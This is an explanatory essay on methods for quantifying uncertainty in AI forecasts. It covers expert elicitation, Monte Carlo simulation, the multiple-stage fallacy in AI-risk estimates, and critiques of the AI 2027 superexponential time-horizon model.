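Statisticians have developed formal procedures for getting numbers from experts. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley created the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which a trained facilitator leads a small group of experts to a distribution they can all accept.

The facilitator and the experts first agree on an exact definition of the quantity. "The doubling time of AI progress" would be too vague, because it doesn't specify the tasks, the success rate or the period. The experts then all read the same summary of the evidence and practise estimating a quantity whose true value the facilitator knows.

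Each expert then writes down judgements in private. In one common version, an expert first gives the lowest and highest plausible values, then the median, then the two quartiles, which split the probability on each side of the median in half. Thinking about the extremes first makes the expert less likely to anchor on a central guess. The facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's answers.

Suppose an expert's median for the doubling time is 5 months and the quartiles are 3.5 and 7 months. A lognormal fitted to these values gives a 5% chance that the doubling time exceeds 11.6 months. The facilitator reports this figure to the expert, who may think it is too high or too low and revise the original answers. This check would catch values like the 60,000 years implied by Lifland's interval.

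The experts next see each other's distributions and discuss why they differ. Finally, the facilitator asks them to agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to the discussion. The experts can agree on this without giving up their own opinions. A recorder fills in standard forms throughout, so outsiders can later see what the group considered and who disagreed.

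SHELF deals well with vague definitions and unshared evidence. Its weak point is the group discussion, where a senior or talkative expert can sway the others. It also has no formal way to test whose judgements deserve more trust.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests the experts. Alongside the questions of interest, they answer perhaps ten or more seed questions from their field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For every question, each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.

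These three numbers divide the possible values into four bins. If an expert's probabilities are right, the true answers should fall into the bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Let *p*ᵢ be these expected shares, *s*ᵢ the shares that actually occur, and *N* the number of seed questions. The analyst calculates

2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

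Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. The first expert's bins contain 0, 5, 5 and 0 true answers, which gives a calibration score of 0.55. The second expert's ranges are too narrow, so the bins contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, and the score is 0.0018.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke added an information score. It measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a uniform or log-uniform distribution over a range slightly wider than the one spanned by all the experts' answers. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Information scores usually vary much less than calibration scores, so the first expert in the example, whose calibration score is 300 times as high, would almost certainly get most of the weight. The final distribution is the weighted average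 of the experts' distributions.

Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the studies when tested on the same seed questions used to set the weights. That comparison favours performance weighting, so they also set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting then beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that multiplies calibration by information. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would occur about one time in a thousand.

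The benefit came from sharper distributions. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted distributions were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but somewhat less well calibrated. Someone who mainly wants to avoid overly narrow ranges, often the concern with AI forecasts, might therefore prefer equal weights.

Forecasts of AI also need suitable seed questions. An analyst could ask for next quarter's benchmark scores, but someone who predicts those well may have no special insight into the time horizon at which AI could replace a company's programmers. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament on existential risk in which experts and skilled generalist forecasters still disagreed substantially after months of structured discussion. They take this as a sign that skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to unprecedented events. Even if Cooke's method can't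 identify the person with the best view of the 2030s, it can still identify people whose ranges are habitually too narrow.

### Recent attempts with experts and language models

Lifland and Jurkovic used parts of these methods in 2025. They defined milestones, wrote down reasons and brought in outside forecasters, but did not weight anyone's forecast by performance on test questions. They published the results side by side, which showed a spread that a weighted average would have hidden. In the more detailed of their two models, the median date for a superhuman coder was 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch.

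The Forecasting Research Institute began publishing results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each description as the best match for actual progress. The institute reported the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress.

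The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. An expert who expected 30% of the panel to choose slow progress would answer 30% whether they were sure of that figure or thought it only a little more likely than not. The critics also objected that the slow scenario already included a good deal of progress, such as AI doing half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person about eight hours. People who expected less might have anchored on it. One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened.

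Some researchers have started to ask language models for parameter values. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes nine models of cyberattacks, with parameters such as the number of attackers and their chance of success. Human experts and language models simulating experts both estimated how these parameters would change as AI systems scored higher on security benchmarks. Simulated experts are cheap and can answer the same question hundreds of times. But different language models learn from overlapping text, and copies of one model have the same training, so a hundred matching answers may be little more evidence than one.

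### Parameter tables, code and bounties

A good record shows who chose each number and why. Lifland and Jurkovic published tables with a range and a reason for nearly every parameter. The entries below come from both their models.

| Parameter | Forecaster | Value or 80% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in early 2025, at 80% success | Both | 15 minutes | METR's measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
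| Doubling time of the time horizon | Both | 2.5 to 9 months | Judgement, weighing several METR trends |
| Time horizon needed for a superhuman coder | Lifland | 1 month to 1,200 years | Judgement |
| Time horizon needed for a superhuman coder | Jurkovic | 16 to 4,000 hours | Judgement |
| Time to handle large codebases | Lifland | 0.5 to 18 months | Judgement, starting from METR's task data |
| Time to handle large codebases | Jurkovic | 0.5 to 18 months | Same reasoning as Lifland |
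| Time to handle large codebases | FutureSearch | 2.4 to 33.9 months | Its own judgement |

The first row has no range, although METR's measurement had error bars. titotal objected to this omission in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. A blank in a table makes such an omission easy to find.

Written reasons also let readers check the arithmetic. To estimate how long AI would take to learn to work without outside feedback, Lifland multiplied three ranges. He estimated that learning to do without intermediate scores would take 1 to 18 months. He judged this to be only 5% to 50% of the way to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, so he multiplied by 2 to 10. He expected earlier progress to have already covered much of the distance, so he also multiplied by 0.1 to 0.5. He recorded that o3-mini, an OpenAI model, combined these ranges into 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed roughly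 right to him.

But if a step covers as little as 5% of the way, the multiplier should go up to 20, not 10. With independent lognormals, a multiplier of 2 to 20 gives 0.8 to 45 months, exactly the range Lifland used, while 2 to 10 gives 0.7 to 27 months. The "10" is probably a slip in the write-up, and the forecast itself probably used 20, but readers couldn't work this out without the written steps.

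Publishing the code also lets readers check whether the program does what the write-up describes. A note added to Lifland and Jurkovic's page in December 2025 described a bug in how the program modelled the speedup of AI research on the way to a superhuman coder. In the note's example, research halfway to that milestone should have been 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the program made it 3.06 times as fast. The bug shifted the model's median by about nine months. Outside criticism had already led to larger changes in May 2025, when Lifland made revisions that the critic Peter Johnson had suggested or inspired. These revisions moved the two models' medians later by 18 and 15 months.

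Interactive models let readers replace a guess without writing code. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Davidson's takeoff model with boxes for the parameters and graphs that respond to them. It also reports a Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 samples. The AI Futures Model's website works similarly. A reader who thinks one value is absurd can see whether changing it affects the forecast, which is more useful than arguing about it in the abstract. Interactive models are less helpful to a reader who rejects the equations, because readers can usually change only the numbers.

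The AI Futures Project also pays its critics. Its *About Us* page offers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the group's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The group has also made bets, including one announced in 2025 in which Diego Basch bet $100, at even odds, that no superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2028. The payments for criticism are small for the work involved. For example, titotal's critique earned $500 and was almost as long as the write-up it examined, so the payments probably serve more to encourage criticism than to compensate critics for their time.

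### The RE-Bench fit

titotal's critique included a case in which the write-up and the code did not match. RE-Bench is a METR benchmark of research engineering tasks. The more detailed *AI 2027* model starts from the date when AI reaches a score of 1.5 on it, which Lifland and Jurkovic considered about the level of the best human. Their write-up describes how they fitted a logistic curve to past top scores and got a date in 2026.

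The data could not determine where the curve of scores would level off, so Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of about 2.0. When titotal used a fitting program to set the ceiling, the curve levelled off near the scores AI had already achieved and never reached 1.5. Lifland replied that this made no sense as a forecast, because reference solutions to the tasks already scored 1.0. He was right, but his reply also confirms that the ceiling came from judgement about the tasks and not from the trend in the scores.

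titotal then looked for the curve in the code and found that it wasn't there. The program used date ranges that the forecasters had entered themselves.

| Source of the date | 80% interval for a score of 1.5 |
|---|---|
| Fitted curve | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland's input | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic's input | August 2025 to November 2026 |

Lifland told titotal that the fit had "informed" the dates. He defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement but agreed that the write-up should have made the adjustment clearer. The practice is acceptable in itself. A wider range like Lifland's was reasonable because the fitted interval reflected only uncertainty about the ceiling, and Lifland and Jurkovic said that it did not represent their full uncertainty.

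titotal had made a mistake as well. The critique originally called the write-up false because it left out the dates that the program used. In fact, the write-up listed them in a table in the section on RE-Bench, and titotal added a correction and an apology. titotal still maintained that a reader would come away thinking that the fitted curve fed into the model.

That complaint is justified, because the record does not explain how the curve led to the dates. The one reason the write-up gives for departing from the fit is that no new top scores had appeared in the first quarter of 2025. That is a reason to expect later dates, yet both ends of Jurkovic's interval are earlier than the fitted curve's.

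## What happens when several guesses are combined

Once every parameter has a distribution, the forecaster has to work out what they imply together. A formula can do this for a few simple models. For the rest, forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces the algebra with repetition:

1. Draw a value for each parameter from its distribution.
2. Run the model with those values.
3. Store the result.
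4. Repeat the first three steps, usually thousands of times.
5. Sort the results and read off the percentiles. With 10,000 results, the 1,000th smallest is the 10th percentile and the 5,000th is the median.

In the first run of the three-input model of coding uplift, for example, the program might draw a present uplift of 1.6, an uplift of 30 at the milestone and a doubling time of 4 months. The gain has to grow from 0.6 to 29, which takes 5.6 doublings, or 22 months, so the program stores June 2028. In the second run, it might draw 2.5, 15 and 6 months, which gives March 2028.

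The resulting percentiles depend on the model's equations, the input distributions and the assumed relationships between inputs. More runs can't correct an error in any of these. With 10,000 runs, the sampling error on a 10% probability is about 0.3 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty in the guesses. Tadepalli warns that a share of draws from this kind of model is not a probability.

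### Multiplying three guesses

Suppose a forecaster estimates the effective compute of a future AI system by multiplying guesses for spending, computation per dollar and software efficiency. Each guess has a lognormal distribution, with an 80% interval from a third of its median to three times its median.

The median of the product is the product of the three medians. If the errors are independent, a high draw for one parameter often coincides with a low draw for another, and the errors partly cancel. The interval for the product is therefore narrower than the one given by multiplying the three low ends and the three high ends. That method makes the product uncertain by a factor of 27 in each direction, which is right only if all three guesses always err in the same direction and to the same degree.

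For independent lognormals, the variances of the logarithms add up. Three equal variances make the standard deviation √3 times as large, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7. If each pair of logarithms has a correlation of ρ, the factor is

3^√(3 + 6ρ)

| Correlation between each pair | 80% interval of the product | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Median divided or multiplied by 6.7 | 3.0 |
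| 0.5 | Median divided or multiplied by 15 | 9.1 |
| 1 | Median divided or multiplied by 27 | 27 |

The mean is above the median because a product can be many times its median but can't be less than zero. In the independent case, 77% of runs give a result below the mean, and the highest tenth of runs contributes 58% of the mean. The mean therefore depends heavily on the upper tail, which often comes only from the lognormal formula. Lifland's guess for the step to large codebases has a median of 3 months, but treating it as a lognormal gives a mean of about 8 months.

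The median suits forecasts of dates, because if the milestone never arrives in some runs, the mean is undefined but the median can still exist. The mean is the right figure for an expected cost or number of deaths, because rare but enormous outcomes should count in proportion to their size.

### Why errors are rarely independent

A simulation normally draws each parameter independently unless somebody specifies a correlation. Assuming independence is also a guess, and often nobody has defended it. Measuring the correlation between errors in two guesses would require many past forecasts of the same two quantities, along with their true values. Almost no such record exists for the parameters of AI forecasts.

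When one person makes all the guesses, the errors are likely to be correlated, partly because the guesses may rest on the same evidence. Kokotajlo's estimates of the present uplift and the doubling time both drew on surveys of Anthropic staff. If the staff overstated their uplift in the later survey, the uplift estimate is probably too high and the doubling time too short, and both errors make the forecast date too early.

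A forecaster's general outlook can also push several guesses in the same direction. One who expects fast progress might put the present uplift at 3 instead of 2, the threshold at 14 instead of 20 and the doubling time at 3.5 months instead of 5. Any one of these changes brings the automated coder about 3 to 6 months closer. All three together cut the wait from 21 months to 9. A simulation with independent draws rarely combines three such values, so it gives very early and very late dates too little probability.

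Errors can also offset each other. A forecaster may know how much AI has improved overall, but not how much of the improvement came from computing power and how much from software. Overestimating one then means underestimating the other, so their product is more certain than it would be if the two errors were independent.

### The Fermi paradox

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the enormous number of stars and the absence of any sign of other civilisations. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued that much of the puzzle comes from multiplying single best guesses.

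"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example with nine factors, which multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises around a given star. Each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Setting them all to 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or an average of 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead left 21.45% of the simulated galaxies empty.

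The average number of civilisations is 100 either way, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. The random draws change how those civilisations are spread across galaxies, with many in some and none in others.

Sandberg and colleagues then applied this to the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. In one approach, they drew each factor at random from published estimates. In the other, they used their own, much wider distributions, which gave a mean of 27 million civilisations but a median of 0.32. They treated the factors as uncorrelated, and noted that strong enough correlations could affect the result, though they found only a modest effect in the two cases they examined.

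### "Dissolving" AI risk

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022) applied the first approach to the chance that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, given that somebody builds AGI. The six steps came from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert.

| Step, assuming that all earlier steps happen | Average answer |
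|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive to deploy | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI encounters situations that let it do great damage | 85.1% |
| AGI permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
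| Product of the six averages | 18.7% |

The averages are geometric means of odds, converted back into probabilities. The odds for each answer are its probability divided by the complement, and the geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* odds. For 1% and 50%, this gives 9%, whereas the arithmetic mean is 25.5%.

Froolow's program then ran 5,000 simulations. In each run, it picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the six answers, so a single run could combine the views of six people. Slightly more than half the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of at least 50%. The geometric mean of odds over all runs was about 1.6%.

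Froolow cared less about this figure than about the spread, and argued that means mislead when people are very uncertain about each step. Low and high answers don't cancel in a chain of probabilities, because an answer of 10% cuts the total to a tenth, while even an answer of 100% can't raise it. Planning for the average world could then mean planning for a world that is unlikely to occur.

### Which mean to use

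Several readers objected that the headline should have been the arithmetic mean of the runs, about 9.65%. One gave an example with two coins. The first is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and both possibilities are equally likely. A player who needs two heads has a 1% chance of winning in the first case and a 49% chance in the second, so the overall chance is the arithmetic mean, 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, and somebody who relied on it would turn down a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, even though that bet is worth $5 on average.

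The objection is correct if the runs represent possible worlds, which is how Froolow described them. The probability of an event is then the weighted average of its probability in each world, where the weights are the probabilities of the worlds. Sandberg and colleagues did the same in their work on the Fermi paradox, calculating the chance of an empty galaxy as an arithmetic average over all the values the Drake equation might produce. Uncertainty made a difference there because the chance of finding nobody doesn't fall in proportion to the expected number of civilisations. The AI model already produces the probability of the event, so there is no expected number to convert into a probability.

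The case for the geometric mean is stronger when pooling the opinions of equally informed forecasters, and some empirical comparisons favour it. But Froolow's runs combined answers from different people, so they didn't represent anyone's opinion. Froolow replied that either average was defensible and that the distribution mattered more.

Uncertainty also explains less of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% than it seems to. The 18.7% is the product of six geometric means of odds. Multiplying the six arithmetic means instead gives 9.7%, almost exactly the arithmetic mean of the simulated results, so the simulation barely changes the answer when arithmetic means are used throughout.

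Mixing different respondents' answers also had a large effect. One commenter imagined a forecaster who gives 10% for each of the six steps and another who gives 99%. Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Drawing each step from either forecaster at random reduces the average to 2.6%, because most runs include at least one answer of 10%. Two such forecasters probably disagree about something that affects every step. Froolow later multiplied each respondent's own six answers, which preserves any tendency to answer high or low throughout.

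| Answers multiplied | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Randomly mixed between respondents | 1.6% | 9.6% |

Mixing therefore nearly halved the arithmetic mean, although the comparison is inexact because some answers were missing. The geometric mean was sensitive to extreme answers. It rose from 1.6% to about 7% when Froolow dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question.

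Other critics objected that the simulation varied only the probabilities and took Carlsmith's six-step structure as certain. If catastrophe can happen in several ways that don't need all six steps, the result is too low, however carefully the forecaster samples. Froolow had acknowledged this limitation but had found no other published model with probabilities for each step. A version with some steps merged gave a similar geometric mean, but that only tests a shorter chain of the same kind.

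Both objections to the 1.6% figure succeed. Froolow's point about the spread holds up better, since a funder might want different plans for a world where AI is easy to control and one where it isn't. But the spread depends on how one divides up the possible worlds. A 10% risk could come from an even chance of a world with a 1% risk and one with a 19% risk, or from a 90% chance of a world with a 0.1% risk and a 10% chance of one with a 99.1% risk. A survey of opinions can't establish which description is correct.

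### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying guesses along a long chain of steps can give poor estimates even without a simulation. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. At 50% for each of the two remaining stages, his chance would have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

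Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used this case to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He identified three ways that multiplying the probabilities of many stages can make an event seem less likely than it is.

Forecasters can make three errors when they multiply the probabilities of successive stages. The first is failing to condition on the earlier stages. The probability of the fifth stage should assume that the first four have happened, and a forecaster who expected them to fail would have learned a lot by then. People find it hard to revise their views that much for a surprise they have only imagined. The second error is leaving out other routes to the same outcome. The third is preferring moderate probabilities. If each of ten steps really has a 95% chance, the total is about 60%, but a forecaster who finds 95% overconfident and uses 80% for each step gets about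 11%.

Respondents to Froolow's survey also estimated the total risk directly, which allows a rough check. Their direct answers had a geometric mean of 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% from multiplying their answers for the individual steps. Some of this gap may come from data cleaning, which changed answers of 0% to 1%. A direct answer of zero therefore counted as 1%, while a product of six answers could fall much lower. Still, at least some respondents whose answers multiplied to a tiny risk evidently didn't believe that result.

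*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, is a longer example. It multiplies the probabilities of ten steps, ranging from 16% to 95%, to get 0.4%. If the typical step were 80% likely instead of about 58%, the result would be 11%. A critic called the estimate unnecessarily conjunctive, meaning that it required too many things to happen together. For instance, very efficient software could make up for expensive hardware, so AGI might not need both to reach a set standard. The critic compared this to estimating the chance that the sum of five bell-curve variables exceeds its mean by requiring each variable to exceed its own mean, which gives 1 in 32 when the answer is 1 in 2. The reply was that the ten probabilities were conditional, and that some would have been far lower otherwise. This answers the objection that the estimate ignored correlation,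 but doesn't show that every step is necessary.

The same dispute arose when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI. The blogger listed five ways to avoid this outcome and gave them chances of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%, each assuming that the earlier ones had failed. The second is that ordinary training aligns AI, the third is that better methods do so if training fails, and the fourth is that people shut AI down after a near miss. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that stating this assumption doesn't ensure that the numbers reflect it. If the failure of ordinary training means that the problem is harder than expected, the third and fourth chances should be lower. Lowering both to 40% would triple the risk to 7.8%.

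### In defence of breaking forecasts into steps

The multiplication itself is not a fallacy. For any events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This holds no matter how strongly the events are correlated. It also guards against the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. Bentham's Bulldog made this point in defence of the 2.6%.

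Yudkowsky's most severe example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that the probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he also questioned whether the method usually leads to bad estimates, and wanted to see more examples first. A commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, broke questions into steps all the time.

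Kaufman's request was reasonable. Trump's nomination is one case, and people remember it because the forecast failed. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a reference entry on the idea, acknowledges that a low probability may have been sensible in August 2015. The clearer mistake was to keep the last two stages at 50% even on the assumption that Trump had passed the first four. Yudkowsky advised against ever using the method, which is much stronger advice than the evidence supports.

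Splitting a question can also push an estimate too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how this happens when a forecaster lists many routes to an event, any one of which would be enough. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If the true figure for each is 2%, the chance is 18%. Harms gave a similar example, in which humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years. A 99% chance of survival each year sounds cautious, but it implies a 63% chance of extinction over the century. A forecaster who also estimated the total directly, before multiplying, would at least notice a gap between the two estimates as large as the one in Froolow's survey.

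## When the shape of the curve is itself a guess

All runs of a Monte Carlo simulation normally use the same equations, so the choice of curve affects every run. The best-documented example in AI forecasting is the model behind *AI 2027*, whose forecast date depended heavily on an assumption about how time horizons grow.

### The time-horizon method

Lifland and Jurkovic published two models in April 2025. The simpler one extends the trend in time horizons until it reaches the horizon that a superhuman coder would need:

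1. Start from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median was 10 years and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months, both in working time, with 2,000 hours to the year.
3. Work out how long the horizon takes to grow that much, starting from a doubling time with a median of 4.5 months.
4. Add time for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, with a median of 4 months.
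5. Shorten the result to allow for AI speeding up AI research along the way, and subtract about a month because companies have better models than the ones they have released.

The third step requires a growth curve. With exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. With superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and with subexponential growth it takes more. Lifland gave these shapes probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. Each successive doubling took 10% less time in superexponential runs and 10% more in subexponential runs.

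Lifland explained the even split in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He had thought growth should probably be superexponential, but he knew of little empirical support for this and others disagreed, so he gave the two main shapes similar weight. The write-up gives no reason for the 10% figure. Lifland and his co-authors later said they had not spent much time comparing functions and had used a simple one.

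### Why the horizon becomes infinite

Let *T*₀ be the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks. The doublings take *T*₀, *T*₀(1 − α), *T*₀(1 − α)² and so on, which is a geometric series. The first *n* doublings together take

*T*₀ × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]/α

As *n* increases, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches *T*₀/α. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months and an α of 0.1, the total approaches 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. titotal derived this result and pointed out that it depends on neither the starting horizon nor the target.

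The table shows how long each curve takes to reach three possible targets, using the median doubling time and leaving out steps 4 and 5.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Subexponential | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 10.0 | 71 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 16.3 | 168 months | 73 months | 37 months |
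| 1,200 years (Lifland's 90th percentile) | 23.2 | 365 months | 104 months | 41 months |

Lifland's median target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This difference shifts the forecast by 28 months on the exponential curve but only 8 months on the superexponential one.

The horizon after *t* months on the superexponential curve is

15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58)

After 45 months the bracket is negative, so the formula gives a complex number, as titotal found when calculating the horizon for 2030. As titotal accepted, somebody could still defend the curve as an approximation that is useful inside a limited range. But the curve reaches Lifland's median target only 8 months before it becomes infinite, so the forecast relies on a part of the curve very close to where it fails.

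A Reddit user tested the model by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. With the median values, this delayed a ten-year horizon on the superexponential curve by only 8 months. In the simulation, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because more than half of the runs used the other two curves, which depend much more on the starting point.

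Lifland and his co-authors replied that the test should have changed the doubling time as well as the starting horizon. In their view, the doubling time depends on the level of capability, so an AI with a much shorter horizon should also have a much longer doubling time. Following the 10% rule backwards from 15 minutes gives a doubling time of about 16 years at 15 nanoseconds, and reaching 15 minutes from there would take about 159 years. This answers the test, but it also means that nobody can sensibly change the starting horizon without changing the doubling time, even though the model treated them as separate inputs.

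The reply doesn't change the 45-month figure, which still depends on α. The simulation drew the doubling time from a distribution, but set α to 10% in every superexponential run. The horizon would reach ten years after 51 months if α were 5%, 37 months if it were 10%, and 22 months if it were 20%. titotal considered α one of the most influential parameters in the model and thought giving it no uncertainty was crazy.

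Lifland added a range for α in May 2025. This moved the median by only one month, which is within the simulation's margin of error. Values above and below 10% probably offset each other near the middle of the distribution, so the range would matter more for the earliest and latest dates.

### The case for superexponential growth

METR's data showed faster doubling since 2024, which gave the curve some support, but this speedup was based on only a few models. titotal argued that it could equally be a new, faster exponential or a temporary gain from training AI to work through tasks with many steps. METR had raised the second possibility itself. Lifland and his co-authors agreed that the speedup was weak evidence and said they relied more on two conceptual arguments.

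One argument for superexponential growth starts with an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length. If its success rate never falls below 80%, however long the task, its 80% time horizon is infinite. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so the time horizon's growth must become superexponential at some point before such an AI arrives.

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure about this argument. METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it succeeds more often than a person would. If even a very capable AI fails more often as tasks get longer, its horizon stays finite. By the end of the year, Lifland and his co-authors were more confident, partly because they had clarified their definition. Task length refers to human working time, so an infinite horizon means that an AI can do everything people can do, at least as efficiently. It doesn't require the AI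 to solve problems of unlimited difficulty.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that to be superhuman, an AI needs only a longer horizon than one person could achieve in a lifetime. By that definition the target is finite, so AI could become superhuman without any superexponential growth. A 40-year career is 80,000 working hours, which the exponential curve in *AI 2027* reaches after about 82 months, in early 2032.

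The argument from infinite horizons also doesn't establish when the curve bends. Growth could be close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite. Lifland and his co-authors thought such a sudden change was conceivable but unlikely. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said a sign of the transition would be success rates starting to fall less steeply with task length, but that this did not seem to be happening yet.

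The other argument is that long tasks share skills. Planning, dividing up the work and correcting mistakes help with almost any long project, while very short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge. An AI that can do a 100-year task may therefore need few new skills for a 500-year task, but going from one minute to five may require many. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar case for software tasks whose results are easy to check. He thinks growth for these tasks is already well into the superexponential phase, because an AI that keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes can keep working indefinitely.

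titotal was very sceptical that this applies to language models in general. They learn from examples, and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. An amateur might get through a week's programming by copying code from tutorials, whereas a year-long project needs somebody with experience. titotal also wanted a measurement that supported the 10% rule in particular. The rule implies that going from one month to two takes about 63% as long as going from one day to two, and nobody had shown this.

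Lifland later tried to check the rule against his own intuitions by estimating how hard successive doublings would be before seeing what curve his estimates implied. The estimates suggested that the rule sped growth up too much at short horizons relative to long ones, and he expected a substantial bend only at horizons of weeks to months. He tried other functions but found none that was both better and as simple. His intuitions therefore support superexponential growth in general more strongly than this particular curve.

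Lifland and Jurkovic gave a third argument, which titotal showed to be mistaken. They wrote that the delay between training and releasing a model had shrunk, and that accounting for this would make the trend look more superexponential. But a shrinking delay makes the public trend look steeper than the underlying one, because newer models come out sooner after training. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

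Peter Johnson, the critic whose suggestions shaped the May revision, thought the model counted the same evidence twice. It already assumed that AI was speeding up AI research, which makes even the "exponential" curve bend upwards. If that speedup in research explains the faster growth since 2024, the same growth can't also be evidence for a superexponential curve. Lifland replied, correctly, that the two effects are separate, but there are too few recent AI models to tell how much each contributed to the faster growth.

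### Different curves through the same points

titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The first was the superexponential curve, whose best fit had a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling time of 0.3855 years and an α of 8.38%. The second, which titotal called "quadexp", has a doubling rate that increases steadily and never becomes infinite. The two curves fit the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second gives a horizon of a few months.

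titotal then drew six curves that somebody could defend, given a plausible reason to ignore some of the points. The table shows when each one reaches the two forecasters' median requirements for a superhuman coder.

| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Reaches Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, with each doubling 20% faster | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential with Jurkovic's median values, including AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
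| Exponential at the faster rate of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-term rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic, levelling off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these and did not consider them equally likely. Lifland and his co-authors liked this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on their own blog. They disagreed about what follows from it. titotal concluded that people should look for plans that work under extreme uncertainty, and they replied that such plans should also cover the possibility that AI advances very soon.

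A new measurement can be too uncertain to show which curve is right. In early 2026, Cotra noted that the best measured 50% horizon was about five hours, and that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The confidence interval for the next leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, is wide enough to include anything from almost no growth to nearly four doublings within a few months, so the measurement could fit most of these curves.

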